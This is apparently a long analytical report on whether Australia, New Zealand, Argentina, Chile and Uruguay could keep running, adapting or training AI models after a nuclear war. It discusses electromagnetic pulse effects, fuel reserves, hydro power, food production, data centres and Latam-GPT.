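Larger data centres could increase the danger to Australia. In a war over AI of the kind Cotton-Barratt describes, an attacker would have reason to hit a rival's computing wherever it was. Australia currently has too little computing to make that worthwhile, but a Queensland campus training Anthropic's best models would be worth hitting, as would the power station and lines that supplied it. Bradshaw argued that local training would bring "significant benefits for national security". That is plausible in peacetime, but in a war between great powers the site could draw an attack, which, if it succeeded, would also destroy the chips that Australia had hoped to take over.

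The worst case is a direct attack on Sydney and Melbourne, either because they are the largest cities of an American ally or to stop Australia from helping the United States recover. This would probably end any chance of Australian leadership in AI, since it would destroy most of the country's chips and kill many of the people who could use them. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how likely such an attack is. Russia has enough warheads to target Australian cities in a large war, while China has a smaller arsenal and would have to give up other targets to do so.

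### An electromagnetic pulse over Australia

A single nuclear weapon detonated high above the atmosphere could affect nearly the whole mainland without hitting any city. Its gamma rays knock electrons loose from the air below, and these electrons curve in the Earth's magnetic field and give off an intense radio pulse lasting less than a millionth of a second. The pulse can damage electronics, especially if long wires carry it inside. The explosion also disturbs the magnetic field itself, which drives currents through long power lines for seconds or minutes. These currents can overheat large transformers or make the grid unstable.

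The fast pulse travels in straight lines, so it reaches only places from which the explosion would be above the horizon. For an explosion at height h, with R as the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres), the reach along the ground is:

reach = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

From a height of 400 kilometres, the horizon is about 2,200 kilometres away. The pulse from an explosion at that height above Pine Gap would reach Adelaide and Darwin. It would also reach Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth, but it would be weaker there because they are close to the edge of its range. Hobart, in Tasmania, is about 2,500 kilometres from Pine Gap and would be out of range. Explosions over North America, Europe or Taiwan would be far below the horizon for every Australian city, so Australia would escape this kind of damage unless someone deliberately attacked it.

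Real experience of the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion is limited to a few tests. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the pulse put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Most of Hawaii's electrical equipment kept working, but it contained almost no microelectronics, which are much easier to damage and now control power stations and data centres.

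Experts disagree about how an electromagnetic pulse would affect a modern grid. A US congressional commission warned in 2008 that a pulse could cause a blackout lasting months or longer. The Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that a pulse could damage control equipment and black out a whole region but would probably destroy few large transformers. If the institute is right, the main task would be to repair the controls and restart the power stations. Both studied the American grid, which has shorter distances between cities than Australia's and many more neighbours that could help.

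Restarting the power grid could be hard in Australia. In September 2016, storms blacked out the whole of South Australia, and the two power plants contracted to restart the state's grid both failed. Engineers brought in electricity from Victoria instead. After an electromagnetic pulse over the whole mainland, Victoria might lose power too. Tasmania, which gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, might still have power, but an undersea cable could carry only a small part of what the mainland needs.

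A data centre's chips sit inside metal cases and racks, usually in a building with a good deal of steel, which would weaken the pulse. Fibre-optic cables don't pick it up. Power supplies, cooling controls and backup generators are probably more at risk because they are attached to longer metal wires. A site could lose its cooling while nearly all of its chips still worked. Technicians might repair enough of the equipment to run a small part of the cluster if they had undamaged spare controllers.

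Australia could protect spare chips and controllers cheaply by storing them switched off, unplugged and inside closed metal containers, where they would very likely survive an electromagnetic pulse. The spares could also replace parts that wear out in ordinary use, so Australia would have good reason to keep a stock even if the danger from a pulse were small.

### What Australia could do at each level

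Australia could easily run AI models. If a thousand H100-equivalents could serve tens of thousands of people at once, 50,000 could serve more than a million. Even if an electromagnetic pulse or a lack of fuel left only 5,000 usable, those would be enough for government, hospitals, farms and engineers. If 10% of them failed each year, about 3,000 would still work after five years. However, someone would need to have stored good open-weight models and the software to run them, and nothing in the government's consultation or its officials' testimony suggests that anyone has been told to.

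Adapting models is nearly as likely, since Australia has enough chips and people for it. The main danger is that the government would assign the engineers and electricity to more urgent work. A model adapted to help with that work, for example by answering questions about Australian farm machinery and power stations, would be the easiest to justify.

Training a new model is possible but would rarely be worth the effort. Australia could gather 10,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the working estimate, at a site with 14 MW of power. At 35% utilisation they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than it took to train any model in GPT-4's class. Poor networking could halve that total. A stored open-weight model would probably still be better, so training a new one would make sense mainly as practice for a team that expected more chips later.

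Those numbers rule out an absolute lead with today's chips but not a relative one, since 50,000 H100-equivalents with coal power and well-fed engineers might be more useful than a larger number in a starving country without a working grid. A finished first stage at Western Downs would make the case much stronger. If that stage were one full building, its 330,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. But Australians would need to be able to run the building without Anthropic, and no published agreement provides for that.

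## New Zealand

Researchers have studied New Zealand's prospects after a nuclear war more closely than those of any other island refuge. The country has no bases like Australia's Pine Gap, and an electromagnetic pulse from an explosion above central Australia would not reach it. Most of these researchers expect there to be enough food for everyone if farms keep working. Fuel and machinery are less certain, so New Zealand is the clearest test of whether survivors of a nuclear war would also keep their technology.

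### A study from 1987 and its update

The New Zealand Planning Council, a government advisory body, published the Nuclear Impacts Study in 1987. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production*, the council assumed a nuclear war of 5,000 to 6,000 megatonnes in the Northern Hemisphere in July. In this scenario, New Zealand's next spring would be 3°C colder than normal and its summer 2°C colder, followed by 18 months at 1°C below normal. Related work from the period estimated that pasture growth would fall by 19–36% in the first year and 11–17% in the second.

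The council's climate estimates are out of date. The largest war that Xia and colleagues model involves 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each. That is 440 megatons, less than a tenth of the explosive power the council assumed. Yet newer models suggest that a severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5°C.

The findings about trade have held up better. The 1987 researchers thought New Zealand was at severe risk because it relied on trade and imported energy, and because its essential services depended on one another. They also asked whether a government could stay in control. In some ways the country was better prepared then than it is now. It had an oil refinery at Marsden Point, north of Auckland, and a new plant that made petrol from domestic natural gas. The plant stopped making petrol in the 1990s and the refinery closed in 2022, so New Zealand now has to send even its own crude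 oil abroad for refining.

Boyd and Wilson updated the study in 2022 and found that food travelled almost entirely by road and only 1.2% of vehicles were electric. Ships between the two main islands also need diesel. Factories and farms import valves, lubricating oil and tyre rubber, and companies often fly in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. Some of the major banks keep operational data overseas, so losing the internet could disrupt wages and payments even if every power station still worked.

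### The fuel disruption of 2026

New Zealand and Australia had a mild test of trade isolation in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran then largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the crude oil for Asia's refineries. Both countries buy most of their fuel from those refineries. The strait was still largely blocked nine months later.

New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) measures fuel stocks in days of normal use. The country held 25 days of diesel on 1 March, according to MBIE's *Impact of the Middle East conflict on our fuel security* (2026). Three weeks later, Newstalk ZB's *All eyes on diesel as Govt set to release latest fuel stocks* reported 18.1 days. By 8 November, stocks had recovered to 25.7 days, with another 27 days on ships, according to MBIE's *Fuel stock and shipping updates* (2026).

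The government didn't ration fuel. MBIE's *Fuel supply disruption response* (2026) says New Zealand entered the first phase of its four-phase response plan on 27 March and has stayed there. In this phase officials mainly monitor supplies. People and businesses used less fuel anyway, partly because it cost more.

Australia had more visible problems. The Nightly's *Fuel crisis Australia* reported that 608 service stations, 8% of the total, had run out of diesel or unleaded petrol. CGTN's *Fuel shortages in Australia spread to hundreds of service stations* (2026) counted 144 stations with no fuel at all in early April and 283 more without diesel. National diesel stocks were about the same in late April (35 days) as in the last quarter of 2025 (32 days), according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *We are currently at Level 2 of the National Fuel Security Plan* (2026). Uneven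 buying and delivery therefore probably caused the shortages, and could do the same after a nuclear war well before a country ran out of fuel.

Australia moved to the second of its four levels, which relies on voluntary fuel savings. It also cut fuel tax, allowed petrol with more sulphur and temporarily lowered companies' minimum stocks by 20%, according to the Australian Government's *National Fuel Security Plan* (2026). By late November only about 1% of stations lacked diesel, but diesel still cost 76 cents a litre more than before the war, according to the Australian Government's *Fuel statistics* (2026).

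The test was mild because fuel shipments continued. Asian refineries still had oil to process, and Australia and New Zealand could afford the higher prices. After a nuclear war, the refineries might have no oil, and the two countries might be unable to afford fuel.

New Zealand's plans also assume that supplies will return. In *Updated approach to the diesel and petrol fuel response plan 2026*, MBIE expects even a larger disruption to push stocks below the legal minimum only temporarily, if at all. Phase 4, the strictest, would first have businesses cut their fuel use by a set amount, following plans developed by fuel users. In *Updated diesel and petrol fuel response plan 2026 and phase 4 settings*, MBIE describes this as a way to protect critical services while officials and companies restore supply.

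If no more fuel ships had unloaded in New Zealand from 8 November, the country would have had about 275 million litres of diesel in ordinary stocks, based on MBIE's figure of 10.7 million litres used a day, and another 87.5 million in a separate strategic reserve. Together these would have lasted 34 days at normal use, 170 days at a fifth of it and 340 days at a tenth. Even very strict rationing would therefore have given the country about a year to find another fuel or learn to farm without one.

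### From a diesel shortage to a dead data centre

MBIE's *Fuel response plan 2026 proposed engagement on phases 3 and 4* notes that freight, food supply, farming and generators all rely on diesel. A data centre uses little diesel directly, but a shortage could still shut one down, as in the following hypothetical chain of failures.

The last fuel tanker arrives in autumn. The government cuts diesel use to a fifth of normal and reserves most of the fuel for farms, milk tankers and food trucks. Power line crews get enough for urgent repairs but stop inspecting lines and clearing trees. In winter a storm brings down a line that supplies an Auckland data centre, and the crew takes several days to reach the fault and find parts. The data centre's generators stop after a day or two because the remaining fuel trucks are busy supplying hospitals and water pumps. When the power returns, a surge destroys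 a cooling controller. Its maker and the expert who would normally fly in to replace it are both overseas. Nearly all the chips still work, but the staff can't run them without overheating them.

Some of these failures would be cheap to prevent. A thousand H100-equivalents draw about 1.4 MW. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so powering them would take about 9,000 litres a day, less than 0.1% of the country's normal diesel use. Three weeks' supply would be about 0.2% of the strategic reserve. Spare controllers are also cheap to buy before a war. Restoring the power lines would be much harder, because it would take crews, vehicles, roads and parts across the whole country.

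An AI data centre would also have to compete for fuel with more urgent needs. The Otago Daily Times' *Fuel rationing to be considered only in severe crisis* lists emergency services, hospitals, banks, transport operators and electricity generators among the priority users. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, in *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, want the law to separate infrastructure that people need to survive, such as water and food transport, from infrastructure that is merely critical. Most AI computing would fall into the second group, unless its owner could show that farmers or doctors depended on it.

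### Could frost-resistant crops replace milk?

Most of New Zealand's surplus food is dairy, which is vulnerable to a fuel shortage because trucks or trains must take milk to large factories every day. Wilson, Payne and Boyd therefore looked at crops that survive frost in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production*. They used linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of quantities under fixed limits, to calculate the smallest area that would give each person 8,686 kilojoules and 81 grams of protein a day. Wheat and carrots needed the least land.

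At current production, frost-resistant crops would meet only 74% of the population's needs even in normal weather. In the 150 Tg case, the researchers cut all yields by 61%, the loss that Xia and colleagues found for New Zealand. The crops would then meet about 29% of needs.

The shortfall arises because farmers plant so little of these crops. Using the study's figures for wheat (9.9 tonnes a hectare and 14,000 kilojoules a kilogram), about 117,000 hectares would meet the whole population's energy needs in a normal year, and about 300,000 hectares if yields fell by 61%. Even the larger area is only a few per cent of the country's farmland. But farmers would need seed, machinery and diesel to plant it, and wheat takes most of a year to grow.

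Cold could also spoil the harvest in some places. The study cites estimates that 3°C of cooling would delay grain ripening by about 40 days in Canterbury, the main grain region, and might prevent it entirely in Southland, in the far south. Grass growth may fall less than grain yields, which is another reason to keep the dairy herds while planting more wheat.

### What the government has adopted

Boyd and Wilson have made proposals for government based on their research. The table combines the main proposals from their submission with those in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025).

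| Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Minimum fuel stocks | In force since January 2025, with 21 days required for diesel |
| Fuel reserve for essential work | About 90 million litres of diesel, under an agreement that ends in August 2027 |
| Closer cooperation with Australia | The two countries have aligned their fuel specifications |
| Public risk assessment that includes nuclear war | Apparently not adopted |
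| Biofuel from canola, tallow or wood | No apparent commitment |
| Seed stockpiles and a food strategy for nuclear winter | No apparent commitment |
| Independent commissioner for catastrophic risk | No apparent commitment |

Most of the measures New Zealand has adopted concern fuel. The government already planned to make major importers hold extra diesel from July 2028, according to Scoop's *Fuel Security Plan Provides Assurance To Kiwis*. The Iran war led to faster action, and workers refurbished two tanks at Marsden Point in just over three months, Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026) reported in July. Z Energy, a fuel retailer, owns the diesel there, but the government decides when to release it.

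In October ministers extended the arrangement to August 2027. If nobody has needed the diesel by then, Z Energy will gradually add it to its ordinary stocks, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027* (2026). The reserve is a response to one crisis, not yet permanent protection against trade isolation. Australia's plans are more ambitious. The Australian Government's *Fuel supply and security* describes a government-controlled reserve of around a billion litres of diesel and jet fuel.

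In August 2025 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published a draft briefing on New Zealand's long-term resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson praised it for encouraging preparation before disasters, but criticised it for concentrating on familiar local hazards and leaving out global catastrophes such as nuclear war. New Zealand can expect help from abroad after an earthquake, but that help might not exist after a nuclear war.

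### Data centres that exist and data centres on paper

New Zealand has long relied on computers in other countries. *Tomorrow's Data, Today's Decisions* (Larsen, 2026) reports that some government data is stored overseas and that the department responsible for the government's cloud agreements has no list of where it all is. The most sensitive data is stored in New Zealand, and in May 2025 the country's electronic intelligence agency took control of a government data centre on a military base in Auckland.

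Microsoft opened its first New Zealand data centre in December 2024, also in Auckland. Amazon planned to build there too, but now puts its equipment in other companies' buildings. Local firms such as Datacom and Catalyst Cloud have sites in several cities, including Wellington and Hamilton.

A reasonable guess is that New Zealand has AI chips equivalent to 3,000 H100s, but this could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Scaling the working estimate of 50,000 H100-equivalents for Australia by population would give about 10,000, but the real number is probably lower because New Zealand relies so heavily on foreign data centres.

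The Singapore-based company Datagrid plans a far larger site near Invercargill, in Southland. Dowell says in *AI data centre boom* that this "AI factory" could draw up to 280 MW, about 6% of national electricity demand. That would power about 255,000 H100-equivalents at 1.1 kW each, which is 85 times the guess for the whole country today. But the site is still a plan, and its builders would have to import all the chips before a war.

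The site is part of a government effort to attract foreign investors to an "AI hub" worth NZ$25–35 billion. Datagrid expects to serve mostly foreign companies. Dowell, in *Why having an AI hub is no guarantee of wealth*, notes that the national AI strategy prioritises using existing models over developing new ones. Dowell also expects large cloud companies to push local firms into finding land, arranging power and putting up buildings.

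Dowell is concerned that New Zealand would earn little from such projects in peacetime. After a war, local staff could keep the buildings cool and powered but might be locked out of the owner's models, as might staff at American-owned sites in Australia.

The connection to Australia could matter as much as any local data centre. New Zealand has four international undersea cables, which carry 99.7% of its internet traffic, and three more are due in the next few years. As long as a cable across the Tasman Sea worked, New Zealanders could use chips in Australia, or Australians could use any chips in Invercargill.

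Cables need repairs, though, and Larsen says one ship, the *CS Reliance*, maintains those in the South Pacific. Two to four of the world's 600 or so cables break each week, so the average cable breaks every three to six years. With fewer ships and fishing boats after a war, cables would break less often, but without the repair ship New Zealand could still lose all of its cables within a decade or two. Satellites might replace a little of the capacity while they and their ground stations lasted.

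### Hydro power in a cold, dry world

Electricity is New Zealand's main advantage. Hydroelectric dams supply more than half of the country's power, geothermal stations about a fifth and wind farms about a tenth, while gas and coal provide most of the rest. If the guess of 3,000 H100-equivalents is right, they would need about 4 MW, less than 0.1% of national demand.

In normal times, the electricity system's main weakness is dry years. Even when full, the storage lakes hold only enough water to generate a little more than a tenth of the electricity the country uses in a year. In August 2024, low lakes and a gas shortage raised wholesale electricity prices sharply. The Tiwai Point aluminium smelter, the country's largest electricity user, cut its consumption to help.

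Nuclear winter could make every year a dry year. Global rainfall dropped by about 58% in the 150 Tg simulation that Coupe described, and in Xia and colleagues' results, rain on farmland was lowest around the fourth year. Cold would further reduce the water reaching the southern hydro lakes, because more of the rain in the Southern Alps would fall as snow and less of the snow would melt in summer. But westerly winds off the ocean bring much of the water that fills these lakes, and they might continue to bring a good deal of it. There seems to be no published model of New Zealand's hydro lakes in a nuclear winter.

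A rough calculation suggests that the grid could cope with a large loss. If the flow of water into the dams halved, the country would lose a little more than a quarter of its electricity. The aluminium smelter, which uses about an eighth, would probably close without trade because it relies on imported alumina and foreign customers. Other export industries would also use less power. Households might face cuts in winter, but the country would still have far more electricity than a small AI cluster needs.

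If Datagrid's data centre existed, closing the smelter would be an especially convenient way to power it. Both sites are near Invercargill and fairly close to the Manapōuri hydro station, which supplies the smelter. The closure would free about twice as much power as the data centre would use.

A shortage of spare parts is a longer-term danger. Water turbines can run for decades, and operators can control an old hydro station largely by hand, but the country imports large transformers, wind turbine parts and most control electronics. Geothermal stations don't depend on the weather, but their turbines come from abroad, and hot mineral-rich fluid wears out their pipes and valves. Auckland also gets some of its power from the South Island through cables under Cook Strait, which are due for replacement in the early 2030s. A computing cluster beside a geothermal or hydro station would avoid much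 of this risk.

### A small research community

New Zealand's universities have well-established AI groups. Researchers at Waikato, for example, created Weka, a machine-learning toolkit that students around the world have used since the 1990s. There seems to be no public count of the country's AI researchers, but a few hundred, including doctoral students, is a plausible guess. Probably only a few dozen of them have trained a large language model. Many New Zealanders with that experience work in Australia or the United States. Those in Australia might be able to return after a war, or to help remotely over an undersea cable.

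New Zealand has fewer specialists than Australia in almost every field, so many sectors would need the same few engineers. Losing one person who understands a cooling system or a hydro station's controls could do more damage than losing a hundred chips.

### Running, adapting and training in New Zealand

New Zealand could run a large open-weight model after a war if, as in Australia, someone had stored the model beforehand. If the guess of 3,000 chips is right, they could serve tens of thousands of people at once. If repairs went badly and 20% of the chips failed each year, about a thousand would remain after five years. Boyd and Wilson's warning about industrial decline matters less at this level than at the others, because a few servers beside a power station could outlast much of the economy.

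New Zealand could also adapt a model, at least for the first few years. Adapting even a large one would take at most a tenth of the guessed national stock of chips, and the country has enough people with the skills. The most useful model would be one that could advise on growing wheat in the cold or keeping dairy factories running without imported parts.

Training a new model would make little sense with the chips New Zealand has today. In theory, 3,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is within the range used to train GPT-4-class models. But engineers would first have to collect and connect nearly every AI chip in the country, and a stored model would probably still be better than the one they trained. A completed Datagrid site, however, could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute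 used to train Grok 4.

Without that site, New Zealand would lead AI development only if Australia and every damaged great power did worse than seems likely. It is more likely to contribute to a joint effort with Australia, by providing power from its dams and geothermal fields and a second place to keep chips and copies of models in case Australia were attacked.

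## Argentina, Chile and Uruguay

Argentina, Chile and Uruguay could keep trading even if shipping stopped, because Argentina has a long land border with Chile and three road bridges to Uruguay. Australia and New Zealand can exchange goods only by sea or air. Pipelines and power lines also cross the South American borders and don't depend on trucks. Argentina has the food, oil and gas that Chile would need, and Chile mines more copper than any other country. But none of the three has many AI chips, and the huge data centres that companies have proposed for Argentina have not been built yet.

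### A plan to feed Argentina and its neighbours

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language network that works to prevent global catastrophes, looked for the Spanish-speaking country in Latin America that could best respond to a sudden loss of sunlight. It shortlisted Argentina, Uruguay and Chile after comparing countries on food production in a nuclear winter, supply chains, political stability and effective government. Its report *Food Security in Argentina* (2023) concentrates on Argentina because the country could produce the most food.

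*Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues, 2024) then tested the plan with a model from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). The paper used Xia and colleagues' estimates of crop losses for 150 Tg of soot, assumed that everyone would share food equally, and calculated month by month how to save the most lives.

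If the meat and biofuel industries continued, people would get about 1,500 kilocalories a day, or 71% of the 2,100 they need. Sending animal feed and biofuel crops to people would raise the supply more than fivefold. A government decision to do this would therefore prevent most of the famine, even before farmers changed their crops.

Under the more ambitious measures, farmers would plant cold-tolerant wheat, maize and rapeseed from the Northern Hemisphere, grow more potatoes, and move crops to more suitable latitudes. Over three years they would expand the planted area from 37 million to 72 million hectares by ploughing up half of the land now used only for pasture. Builders would put up simple greenhouses, paper mills would switch to making sugar from wood, and the coast of Chubut province would produce seaweed. With all these measures, Argentina could produce 14,000 kilocalories per person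 per day, half of what it produces now, counting crops used for animal feed and biofuel.

Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues say the surplus could save almost 300 million people. That number seems to include Argentina's own population of about 45 million, because 14,000 kilocalories a day for each Argentine is enough to feed 300 million people in total. If so, the surplus would feed about 255 million people in other countries.

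Even that depends on generous assumptions. The plan cites a proposal to build 2.3 million hectares of greenhouses within two years, 360 times the present area. Covering that much land with a single layer of plastic film 0.15 millimetres thick would take about 3 million tonnes of plastic, and Argentina makes well under a million tonnes of polyethylene a year. The country also made less than half of the 5 million tonnes of fertiliser it used in 2020, and doubling the planted area would take more. The researchers left the effects of industrial breakdown to future work.

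A simpler, more conservative calculation in the same paper includes only five crops, grown on the land they occupy today. By this estimate, they would still provide about 1.5 times the food Argentines need after 150 Tg of soot. The surplus would feed more than 20 million people, about twice the number who would go without food in Chile. Argentina could therefore probably feed itself, Chile and Uruguay. Feeding hundreds of millions would require fertiliser, plastic and ships that might not be available.

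Silvia La Ruffa, who ran Argentina's national risk management system, wrote the foreword to the 2023 plan. She acknowledged that the country's disaster plan didn't cover a sudden loss of sunlight and invited the group to join an official advisory council. The government changed six months later, and there seems to be no public sign that the new one has taken up the proposals.

### Fuel, power and industry

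| | What it has | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Oil, gas, refineries, nitrogen fertiliser, nuclear engineers, transformer factories | Drilling equipment, gas turbine parts, phosphate, uranium, electrical steel, electronics |
| Chile | Copper, solar and hydro power, refineries | Nearly all its oil, most of its gas and coal, solar panels and their electronics |
| Uruguay | Hydro and wind power, one refinery | All its oil, wind turbine parts, electronics |

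Argentina is better supplied with fuel than Australia or New Zealand. It produces more oil than its refineries use, and those refineries make most of the country's petrol and diesel. Argentina would therefore avoid the diesel shortage that starts the chain of failures in the New Zealand example. Its farms, repair crews and trucks could keep working for years on rationed domestic fuel.

Argentina's energy supply is vulnerable because much of its oil and gas now comes from Vaca Muerta, a shale formation in Patagonia. A shale well typically loses more than half of its output within two years, so companies must keep drilling new ones, using pumps, drill bits and control systems that come largely from the United States. If drilling stopped, production would fall quickly, and older conventional fields, which decline more slowly, would become more important. Gas power stations, which generate about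 half of Argentina's electricity, also need new turbine blades every few years, and only a few companies, all in the Northern Hemisphere, make the most advanced ones.

Argentina has three nuclear power reactors, and its state-owned company INVAP designed the research reactor that Australia runs near Sydney. The power reactors use natural or slightly enriched uranium, so Argentina would not need a large enrichment industry to fuel them. It has uranium deposits but closed its last uranium mine in the 1990s. The reactors supply less than a tenth of the country's electricity. Its nuclear engineers may matter more, because people who can build a reactor's control system could probably also repair a data centre's cooling.

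Chile gets more than a fifth of its electricity from solar panels, many of them in the Atacama Desert, one of the sunniest places in the world. In a severe nuclear winter, the panels would produce little for a year or more. Chile's copper would still be valuable because motors, cables and transformers all need it. Argentine factories make transformers and could get the copper from Chile and the special steel from Brazil. The region could therefore build new transformers, while New Zealand could only salvage existing ones.

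Uruguay usually gets more than 90% of its electricity from renewable sources, mainly dams and wind farms. Low rainfall would reduce the output of its dams, but Argentina could send electricity from its gas plants through the high-capacity power lines that connect the two countries.

### Data centres in use and on paper

Chile ranked first in the 2026 Latin American AI index with 71.4 points, but it had only 2.1% of the region's GPUs (Nogales, 2026, *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*). The index also covers areas such as policy and skills, so a country can rank first with very little computing power.

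Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) counts 66 data centre projects in Chile, 42 data centres in Argentina and 10 in Uruguay. As in Australia, these counts are a poor guide to AI capacity. Leila Miller reported for Reuters in September 2026 that Argentina had only small data centres, mostly in Buenos Aires. Google already had a data centre near Santiago and was building one in Uruguay, while Amazon was moving ahead with a very large site in Chile. Neither company has published how many AI chips these sites will hold.

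If Latin America had 100,000 H100-equivalents, Chile's 2.1% share would be 2,100. Argentina and Uruguay might add another thousand between them, which makes a working guess of 3,000 for the three countries. The guess for New Zealand is about the same, though it has less than a tenth as many people. The regional total is an assumption, so the guess for the three countries could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

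The best-known proposal is Stargate Argentina, a data centre of up to 500 MW in Patagonia that could cost $25 billion. OpenAI signed a letter of intent with the Argentine company Sur Energy in October 2025. New Energy Events' *OpenAI signs letter of intent for data center in Patagonia* explains that OpenAI would invest nothing at first and would buy computing only after the site was built. OpenAI called the project a "potential opportunity", according to Corporate Knights' *OpenAI selects Argentina for its first data centre in Latin America*. In August 2026 Sur Energy's co-founder, Emiliano Kargieman, was still looking for a site and waiting for OpenAI to sign the final contract.

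The table converts this project and others that Miller describes into H100-equivalents, at 1.1 kW each. It assumes that developers would fill every site with AI chips.

| Proposed site in Argentina | Power | H100-equivalents | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Sur Energy, Patagonia | Up to 500 MW | 450,000 | Letter of intent, no final contract |
| Pampa Energía, Neuquén | 20–40 MW pilot, up to 500 MW later | 18,000–36,000 for the pilot | Seeking initial agreements by the end of 2026 |
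| FlexDomes, Neuquén | 120 MW first stage | 110,000 | Looking for investors |
| Green Capital, Chubut | 300 MW first stage | 270,000 | Looking for investors |
| Bahía Blanca free trade zone | 30 MW first stage | 27,000 | IT park under construction, investment agreements pending |

The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports* notes that almost none of the Patagonian projects have broken ground. But even Pampa Energía's pilot would have at least six times as many AI chips as the guess for all three countries today. It would also be next to a gas power station close to wells that could supply the station, an unusually good location for a data centre that had to run without imported fuel. Building this one modest site could therefore change the region's prospects more than the publicity for the largest project.

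The public machines are small. Argentina's Clementina XXI, at the national weather service in Buenos Aires, has about 300 Intel GPUs, equivalent to perhaps 250 H100s. Chile's national supercomputing laboratory uses AMD-based machines made by the Chinese company Lenovo, according to MADBOXPC's *Lenovo fortalece la supercomputación del NLHPC para impulsar la investigación científica* (2026). The University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile, plans to spend $4.5 million on a supercomputer, enough to buy little more than a hundred top AI chips with their servers. In early December 2026, Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026) still described the university's computing centre as yet to be installed.

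### What Latam-GPT shows about the region's skills

Latam-GPT is an open-weight language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) built with institutions across Latin America. CENIA presented it in February 2026 and released the weights in June. It is the best evidence of what the region's engineers can do, though they adapted an existing model rather than training one from scratch.

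They started with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, trained it further on about 300 billion tokens of mostly regional text, and then taught it to follow instructions. This approach is common. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that 14 of the 25 government-backed model projects that name a starting model used one from the Llama family.

The amount of computing follows from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token:

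6 × 70 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations

That is less than a hundredth of the computing used to train a model in GPT-4's class. *Latam GPT* (Florez 2026), a set of slides by the head of the project's pre-training team, lists the hardware as 128 or 256 Nvidia H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s but more memory. The slides put the run at six days on 128 chips. That is too short, because the run would take more than 11 days even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, and about 33 days at 35% utilisation. The stated cost of $360,000 also fits a longer run, since over six days it would be almost $20 per chip-hour, several times the usual price.

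IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports that the first version of Latam-GPT ran on Amazon's cloud and that the project cost $550,000, funded by CENIA and the Development Bank of Latin America. The full cost may have been higher, since Interesante's *Can Latin America Build Its Own ChatGPT?* mentions $2 million in Amazon cloud credits. The engineers would lose access to Amazon's machines when the connection failed.

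CENIA released the weights without test results, so in *Local Knowledge at a Price* the language-model researcher Vladimir Araujo compared Latam-GPT with the model it was built from and two newer, smaller open-weight models. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100.

| Test | Latam-GPT (70B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning in Spanish | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
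| School mathematics in Spanish | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |

Latam-GPT gained a little knowledge of Latin America but became noticeably worse at reasoning. Araujo attributes the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model had already learned. Florez's slides also show its score on a general knowledge test falling from 73% to 63%. Weaker instruction training may account for some of the loss.

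A team adapting a model after a war could make the same mistake. An assistant that had learned about Argentine tractors but could no longer do arithmetic would be dangerous on a farm. Araujo suggests leaving the model unchanged and letting it look up local documents as it answers. This is another reason for an isolated country to store a recent model with a good digital library.

The weights are on Hugging Face, an American website that would probably be unreachable. According to the copy of the model card there, they need about 140 gigabytes of memory, just within the capacity of two H100s. The newer models in the table would be better ones to save.

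The group of specialists is small. Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page lists 14 members, though others may have worked on the project. But Argentina and Uruguay have large software industries for their size, and many of their programmers work for foreign clients who would disappear in a nuclear war. Retraining some of these programmers to maintain AI systems would be easier than finding more chips.

### Borders, trade and politics

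Several of the rail lines between Argentina and its five neighbours are disused or meet a different track width at the border. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' plan lists these links as one of Argentina's strengths and wrongly counts six neighbours. Most overland freight goes by truck. The main road between Buenos Aires and Santiago crosses the Andes at about 3,200 metres, and snow already closes it for days at a time in winter. Nuclear winter could close it for months at the time Chile most needed food. Ships could still sail around the southern tip of the continent if they had fuel.

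Pipelines would be more dependable than the road if governments left them open. In 2004 Argentina ran short of gas and began cutting its exports to Chile, and by 2007 it had almost stopped them. Chilean power companies burned more coal and diesel, and Chile built terminals to import gas by sea. After a nuclear war, Chile could not burn extra coal and diesel or import gas by sea for long. It could bargain better by offering copper for Argentine gas, but Argentina's government might still cut exports again if its own voters were cold.

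Shared power grids can also spread failures. In June 2019 a fault on Argentine power lines blacked out nearly all of Argentina and Uruguay. A country that relied on its neighbour's electricity would need a way to disconnect quickly and restart its own grid alone.

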